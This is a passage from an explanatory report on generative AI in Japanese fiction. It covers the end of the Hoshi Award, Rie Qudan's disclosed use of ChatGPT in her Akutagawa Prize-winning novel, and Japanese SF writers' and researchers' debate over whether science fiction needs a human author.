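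The Hoshi Award received 2,725 entries in 2026, and on 30 November Nikkei announced that the current contest, with winners due in February 2027, would be the last. The organising committee said the award had largely fulfilled its original role, and it did not blame AI. Marina Hoshi called it something of a miracle that so large a prize had lasted fourteen years.

### Rie Qudan and the Akutagawa Prize

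The best-known Japanese dispute over AI in fiction concerns a general literary prize. In January 2024, Rie Qudan won the Akutagawa Prize, an award for early and mid-career writers, with *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, which is set in a near future where generative AI is everywhere. The dispute began when she told reporters that 5 percent of its text came from generative AI.

Qudan later stressed that the generated text was confined to the replies of AI-built, the novel's chatbot, and that she had adapted it to fit the story's flow. Good e-Reader quotes her as saying that the borrowed text "barely makes up a whole page" and that her earlier comments were overblown. This conflicts with her earlier figure of 5 percent, since one page would be 5 percent of a book only if the book had twenty pages. The one-page figure is probably more accurate, because Qudan gave it after looking at the text again, while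 5 percent sounds like an estimate made on the spot.

The amount of copied text may not be the best measure of ChatGPT's part in the book. The Japan Times reports that Qudan told the broadcaster NHK that the novel "really started with chatGPT" and that she had made full use of it in conceiving the story. A record of the kind Ashizawa recommends could show how many lines she took, but it would be much less help in measuring how far her conversations with the program had shaped the plot.

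The prize judges were untroubled. One of them, the novelist Shuichi Yoshida, said that AI had hardly come up in their discussions and that they might have seen it as "just another character in the story", according to *Japan author sparks debate after revealing she used AI in book*, a Kyodo report in the South China Morning Post from early 2024. Book contest organisers were more doubtful about AI's effect on authors' creativity, though most thought the models of early 2024 were still a long way from producing an excellent novel alone. A veteran editor told Kyodo that it was hard to tell whether a writer had used AI, and that some readers might feel cheated.

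Qudan's readers do not seem to have been cheated. She used a chatbot to write a chatbot's lines, in a book that is partly about how hollow such language can be. Her narrator complains that the chatbot, AI-built, explains things she never asked about and has grown used to stealing other people's words without shame. In *The novel that turned ChatGPT panic into art* (2025), Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke admired how Qudan had found inspiration in the same empty, flattering prose that fills many writers with dread. The defence works because of the novel's subject, so it would not cover a writer who used the same amount of generated text for the narrator's private thoughts.

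### Does SF need a human author?

SF writers have continued to discuss AI with each other and with researchers. *Science fiction novelists "using" generative AI as a tool* (Harada, 2024) was part of a debate on generative AI and creative activity in the Japanese Cognitive Science Society's journal. At the national SF convention in July 2026, audience members asked the latest Hoshi winners about AI, and the speakers compared how they used it and what they thought of it. In *作家・円城塔とAI研究者・今井翔太が語る「AI、創作、そして『攻殻機動隊』」* (Forbes JAPAN, November 2026), the novelist Toh EnJoe, who wrote scripts for the new *Ghost in the Shell* television series, discussed AI and creative work with the AI researcher Shota Imai.

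Motoko Arai, an SF novelist who judged the first Hoshi contest and returned for the last, recalled in Nikkei's *第14回 日経「星新一賞」* (2026) that AI fiction was a dream when the award began. She said it was now real and that she was looking forward to the entries. This report found no Japanese SF novelist who publicly refuses to use AI tools. Some surely do refuse, but writers who carry on as before have little reason to announce it.

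Hirotaka Osawa, an AI researcher at Keio University who chaired the convention panel, was interviewed in Huawei's *AI will inspire sci-fi writers, not replace them* while he was president of SFWJ. He accepted that AI might be able to generate science fiction, but he thought that people generally want literature by humans because SF is "a form of human-to-human communication". He also thought that a program could help an author without replacing what the author thinks and imagines.

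Osawa's argument does not depend on machines writing badly, so better models don't refute it. It fits Takinouchi's story easily, because Takinouchi decided what the generated draft should become. How far the argument applies to Shijima is less clear, because Shijima felt more like someone choosing than writing, although an editor who compiles an anthology also communicates something by choosing.

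The AlphaPolis readers' prize is a harder case for Osawa, since readers rewarded a story written mostly by a machine. He could answer that they may have believed a person was addressing them, and that some would have felt differently had they known. If so, his argument protects human writers only where readers can find out how a story was made. In the same interview, he said every company should be open about the technology it uses.
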